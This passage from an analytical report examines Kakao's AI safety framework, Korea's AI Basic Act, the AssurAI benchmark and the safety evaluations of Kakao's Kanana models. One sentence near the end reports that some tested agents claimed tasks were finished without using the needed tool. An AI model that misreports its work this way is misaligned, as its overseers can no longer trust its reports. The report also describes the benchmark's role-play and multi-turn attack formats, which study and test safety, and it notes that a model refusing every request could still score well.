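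The agreement lets Kakao obtain outside evaluations, but Kakao mentions no duty to submit its models for testing or to publish the results. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, said in *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview in Asia Economy, that the institute would begin building a risk management system that year with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao. Kim argued that even AI companies do not fully understand the dangers hidden in their systems.

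Companies know how their products work, and a standard written without them might be impractical. But this cooperation could also create a conflict of interest. Kakao lists a seat on the committee that prepared the institute's creation, and Kim, the institute's director, now sits on Kakao's external advisory panel, whose launch Lee reported in July 2026. If the institute evaluates Kakao's models, Kim will be advising a company that the institute is judging. The findings could still be correct, but it would be more important for the institute to publish its methods and full results.

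### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI and to those that build products on other companies' AI, so it covers both Kanana and ChatGPT for Kakao. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes separate duties for generative, high-impact and high-performance AI.

The duties on generative AI clearly apply to Kakao. It must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label what the AI produces, with clear labels on realistic fakes. A company that fails to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). These rules turn part of Kakao's transparency principle into law, but they do not require a risk management cycle.

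High-impact AI is AI that can significantly affect people's safety or basic rights in certain fields, including health care, transport, recruitment and loan assessment. Companies must check whether a system is high-impact before deploying it. If it is, they must tell users and take safety measures, including human oversight. They must also try to assess its effects on basic rights. Within the Kakao group, these duties are most likely to apply to affiliates. A KakaoBank model that decides who gets a loan is the clearest candidate, while a taxi-dispatch system is harder to classify. Affiliates have their own reviewers, so their compliance may depend little on Kakao's AI Safety team.

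The duties that most resemble Kakao ASI are those for high-performance AI. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle and set up a risk management system. According to the legal publisher Chambers, that system must monitor and respond to safety incidents, and the company must submit the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. DLA Piper adds that the AI system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to users' safety and basic rights. Kanana probably falls outside this class, for the same reason it probably falls outside the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. If so, most of Kakao ASI remains voluntary for Kakao's own models.

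The Act still adds two things that Kakao's framework lacks. First, people affected by an AI system can ask for a clear explanation of the logic behind its output, as far as this is technically and reasonably feasible. Kakao also promises to explain its AI, but not where an explanation would harm its competitiveness. The Act has no such explicit exception, although a company might argue that revealing a trade secret is unreasonable. Second, the ministry can investigate breaches of the labelling rules and the safety duties, and order a company to suspend or correct the activity. A company that ignores the order faces the same maximum fine of 30 million won. That is a small sum for a business of Kakao's size, so the power to suspend is likely to matter more than the fine.

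## What model tests and outside observers show

Since Kakao launched the framework, it has reported two evaluations of how its models responded to difficult questions. The South Korean government has reported one such evaluation.

### Kakao's own tests

At its developer conference in September 2025, Kakao announced that it had applied Kakao ASI to its Kanana-1.5 model in July and posted the safety results on its website (Kakao, 2025). The announcement contains no method or scores. Kakao had released four Kanana-1.5 models as open source on 23 May (Kakao, 2025), so anyone could download them about two months before the July evaluation. Kakao may have run earlier tests that it did not publish. The May release did not break a public promise, because Kakao did not publish its rule against releasing a high-risk model until June.

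A release rule is most useful if Kakao applies it before people can download a model. This timing matters more for an open-source model than for a chatbot, because Kakao can change a chatbot on its own servers but cannot retrain copies that other people have downloaded.

The second evaluation is better documented. On 28 July 2026, Kakao released two small language models, Kanana-2 1.3B and Kanana-2 3B. The numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. On 18 August, it published a safety comparison with models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives the overall scores, where higher means safer:

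| Kakao model | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Edaily reporter Kim (2026) writes in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* that Kakao made the 1.3B model by cutting parameters from the 3B model. Cutting parameters can damage what a model has learned, so the unchanged overall score is mildly reassuring. But Kim reports that the two models had different strengths, with the smaller one doing well on crime and illegal activities and the larger one on sexual content, child protection and violations of rights.

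Kakao ran the comparison on a testing platform it had built. Its staff had previously sent test questions to each model and scored the answers by hand, according to *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다* (박, 2026), a report from Kakao's October 2026 developer conference. Manual testing became impractical as the number of models and services grew.

### How AssurAI works

The questions came from AssurAI, a test set that KAIST (a science and technology university), the standards body TTA, Kakao and others built because most safety tests are in English. According to press reports, it has 35 risk categories and 9,560 items. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) confirms the 35 categories, but 9,560 is only the number of text items. The full set has 11,480 items, including 1,160 for images, 430 for video and 330 for audio. Kakao was testing language models, so it probably used only the text items.

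The builders adapted 30 of the risks from the AIR 2024 risk classification and five from work by the research group MIT FutureTech. They chose risks that are recognised internationally, matter in Korean society and are practical to write questions about. The list includes weapons, hate speech and over-reliance on AI, which is the subject of Kakao's tenth principle.

Researchers wrote the first tenth of the items by hand. Paid online workers then produced the rest from those samples, and three people labelled each item independently. Experts from several universities checked for errors and bias. Kakao's role was to test the questions on commercial models and send back the results so that the others could improve the set.

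The items come in eight formats. Some are plain questions, while others give the model a role to play or steer it towards a dangerous subject over several turns of conversation. A model that refuses a direct request for help with fraud may still help when playing a criminal in a story.

Another AI model, the judge, then scores the answers. In the builders' own trial, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which rated each answer from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). They tried four open models:

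| Model | Average safety rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | 3.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.87 |
| Mistral | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.30 |

Llama's rating was significantly lower than the others. The differences among the other three, up to 0.11 points, were not statistically significant.

### What a score of 0.70 can show

Kakao's lead over Qwen is fairly clear, but its lead over Gemma is harder to interpret. If Kakao converted the same five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the 1.3B model's lead of 0.02 over Gemma would equal about 0.08 points on the original scale. In the trial by Lim and colleagues, a gap of 0.11 points between two models was not statistically significant. The 3B model's lead would be about 0.16 points, which is still modest.

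A different judge, or different weights for the categories, could change the order of two models this close together, and that is probably a bigger problem than chance. If the 9,560 questions were independent, random variation in the gap between two models should usually be below 0.01. They are not fully independent, because the workers modelled most of them on a smaller set of samples, but there are still a lot of them.

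The category weights matter because AssurAI has 900 text questions each on discrimination and privacy but 150 on weapons. If every question counts equally, discrimination and privacy together make up nearly a fifth of the score and weapons less than 2 per cent. Kakao regrouped the 35 categories into five, but neither Asia Economy nor Kim explains how it combined them into one number. They also do not name the judge or the exact versions of Gemma and Qwen.

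A score of 0.70 could come from many mediocre answers or from a mixture of excellent and terrible ones, so it does not mean that 30 per cent of the answers were harmful. The mixture would be more worrying in a public chatbot. The score also does not measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, could do very well on safety.

Kakao's part in building the test is another reason for caution. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads its AI Safety team, co-wrote the AssurAI paper, so Kakao was already familiar with the questions when it used them to compare its models with competitors'. None of the reports suggests that it trained Kanana-2 on them, and a Korean company has good reason to help build a Korean test. But developers who have spent months thinking about a test's categories can also improve a model's score without making it equally safe in other areas.

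Outsiders can check much of this more easily than most other claims about Kakao ASI. Lim and colleagues released AssurAI to the public, and anyone can download the two Kanana-2 models. Another laboratory could repeat the comparison with several judges and report how their results differ. Kakao would make that easier by publishing its judge, scoring instructions and weights.

The scores also measure models, not the services people use. A service that runs the Safeguard filter, which Kakao (2025) has released as open source, may be safer than the model alone.

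### Did the tests come before the release?

It is unclear whether Kakao tested Kanana-2 before releasing it. Kim Kyung-hoon called the evaluation an effort to check open-source models "in advance", which suggests it did. But Kakao called the evaluation a starting point for expanding routine tests before release, so such tests were probably not yet standard for every model.

Kakao may have finished the tests before the release, even though the results came out three weeks after it. Asia Economy and Kim give dates for the release and the announcement but not for the tests. Kakao could clear this up by listing the test date and risk grade on each model's download page.

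### The government's evaluation

On 29 December 2025, the science ministry published South Korea's first safety evaluation of an AI model. The ministry, the Korea AI Safety Institute and TTA had evaluated Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), it scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. Kim describes the foreign models as similar in size. Neither report includes the scores, so they don't show how large Kanana's lead was.

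This evaluation is better evidence than Kakao's own tests because public bodies ran it with their own tools. However, TTA had built AssurAI with Kakao, and the institute was already doing joint research with the company on safety evaluation. The government's aim was to develop its ability to test advanced AI, not to audit Kakao.

The choice of competitors makes the result less impressive. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 17 months before the evaluation, and it finished clearly last in the AssurAI trial. The government may have used different questions, but Llama 3.1 was probably not hard to beat. A comparison with a current Korean rival would have been more useful to someone choosing between Korean services.

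Kakao deserves some credit for having a public result. In January 2025, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told Asia Economy that its evaluation results would stay confidential. By April 2026, the institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models but published only their names and the subjects of the tests. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026) reports that Kanana was the exception. Kim has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company refuses, and may hide a model's name if the company asks.

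That exception could bias the published results, because they will look better than the full set if companies can block bad ones. Kanana's good result may be accurate, but readers cannot know how many worse results remain private or how Kakao would have responded to a bad one.

The evaluation also was not a check before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (August 2026) reported that South Korea had no procedure for pre-release testing of AI models and had never tested a Korean model before its release.

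Kakao and the institute have since agreed to work together on such tests, in a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026. The institute will start by evaluating language models before and after deployment. The two will later add models that handle images and sound, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Kakao will supply the models and computing infrastructure, while the institute will run the evaluations and improve the methods. They will review the results together, according to *카카오-AI안전연, AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축 MOU 체결* (고, 2026).

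This is the most promising development so far, because outside testers could find a problem while Kakao can still hold back the model. It would also help Kakao meet the Seoul pledge's clause on outside evaluation. But 고 mentions no duty to publish the results or to delay a release after a bad result. Joint review lets Kakao correct factual mistakes, but it also lets the company argue for a more favorable interpretation. The institute could reduce that concern by publishing its own findings alongside Kakao's reply.

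### Why model scores are indirect evidence about the framework

A good score does not show that Kakao ASI produced it. Kanana-2 may be fairly safe because its developers chose good training data, and a small model may not contain the information needed for some kinds of dangerous help. Kakao could have got the same result with a weak review process. A careful process might also find a dangerous model and stop its release, and the public would never see that model's score.

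To judge the process, outsiders would need to know how many models AI Safety graded high, what the developers changed, and whether the new grade was lower. If Kakao published even one model's scores before and after retraining, readers could see how the release rule was applied. The reports on Kanana-2 give no risk grade and mention no change that followed from the tests. 박 writes that development teams can use the platform's results as a reference, which does not make a particular score binding.

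In an article on the October 2026 conference, 박 reports that it is difficult for every service to go through all the approval steps, so Kakao also distributes guidelines to reduce risks in advance. Outsiders therefore can't assume that every Kakao AI service has had the full review, and 박 does not report how many have.

Kakao also announced a second version, Kakao ASI 2.0, at the conference. It keeps the ethical principles and the cycle but divides risks into three types, five risks and 12 detailed risks, each with its own test scenarios. Kakao wrote it mainly with agents in mind. Kim Kyung-hoon said that an agent needs a check at each step for whether it has exceeded what the user authorised, and that Kakao would introduce such measures as soon as possible. Some of those controls were therefore not yet in place in October 2026.

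In September 2025 Kakao described tools that let ChatGPT for Kakao send a KakaoTalk message for a user. Such an agent could write a polite message and send it to the wrong person. AssurAI scores are little help in judging that risk, so Kakao will need to test what its agents do as well as what they write. The Korean institute and its Singaporean counterpart found related problems when they tested agents from unnamed developers. According to 이, some agents did their tasks well but handled sensitive data carelessly, and some reported work as finished when they had not used the necessary tool.

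### Press and expert reception

Coverage of the framework's launch in October 2024 added little to Kakao's announcement. Asia Economy's report lists the three parts of Kakao ASI and their purpose but quotes nobody from outside the company.

The press treated the 2026 test results similarly. 변 (2026) attributes the ranking and both charts to Kakao, but the headline, *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다*, states as fact that Kanana-2 beat its rivals on safety. Kim's article includes praise from Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI. Ha recommended Kanana-2 in July, before the safety results came out, as a small, fast model for Korean-language agents. That opinion concerns the model's usefulness and Korea's AI industry, so it does not support the safety claims.

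By October 2026 some coverage had become more analytical. 유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로*, describes Kakao and Naver as part of a wider move from self-checks to outside verification. In July, Naver had published a second version of its framework, with 110 detailed risks that it tracks from planning until after launch. Kakao lists 12 risks, which does not necessarily make its framework weaker, since a short list can be easier to use and each item may be broader.

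None of these reports includes an independent assessment of Kakao ASI by a scholar, a civil society group or an organisation that tracks company safety frameworks. Reporters who work from a press release on the day of an announcement seldom have time to get one, so the absence of expert praise or criticism in their articles doesn't show what experts think of the initiative.

An outside rating could fill the gap because it would examine Kakao's procedures as well as its models. Asia Economy's interview with Kim Myung-joo mentions a rating of six AI companies' risk management by SaferAI, a French non-profit. Anthropic came first with only 2.22 points out of 5, and OpenAI scored 1.61. A similar rating for Kakao would need to allow for its smaller models, but it could still assess whether the company defines its risk grades and follows them.

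In the same interview, Kim Myung-joo said that AI companies do not fully understand the dangers hidden in their systems. This is the closest thing to expert criticism of Kakao, but it concerned the whole industry. One of the dangers Kim mentioned was chatbots whose cultural biases change with the language of the question. That supports the case for a Korean test like AssurAI, and for having someone other than the developer run it.

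### The advisory panel

Kakao now gets some outside advice directly from a seven-member panel, which first met in June 2026 and held its first regular meeting on 29 July. The panel advises the group's ethics subcommittee, now called the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee. Lee lists its members as five professors, whose subjects include software, philosophy and ethics education, along with Kim Myung-joo and the head of a UNICEF centre.

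This expertise is useful to a company like Kakao. An engineer may know how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but someone from UNICEF is more likely to ask what happens when a lonely 13-year-old talks to it every night. Byun Soon-yong, who helped write Kakao's tenth principle, can explain what it was meant to prevent, though a member who didn't work on it might judge it more critically.

The panel's influence depends on what Kakao shows it and does with its advice. Kakao has promised to make related activities public. Lee does not report that members will see risk grades or unpublished test results, or that Kakao must explain itself when it rejects their advice. If Kakao publishes only meeting dates and photographs, outsiders will learn very little. A short list of the panel's recommendations with Kakao's answers would be much more useful to them.

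Kim Myung-joo is among the people in South Korea best placed to tell Kakao where its tests are weak. But the conflict between the roles of institute director and Kakao adviser became more concrete in September, when the director signed the agreement under which the institute will evaluate Kakao's models. Kim Se-woong, chair of the subcommittee that the panel advises, signed for Kakao. Kim Myung-joo could keep the advisory role and leave decisions about Kakao's evaluations to colleagues at the institute.
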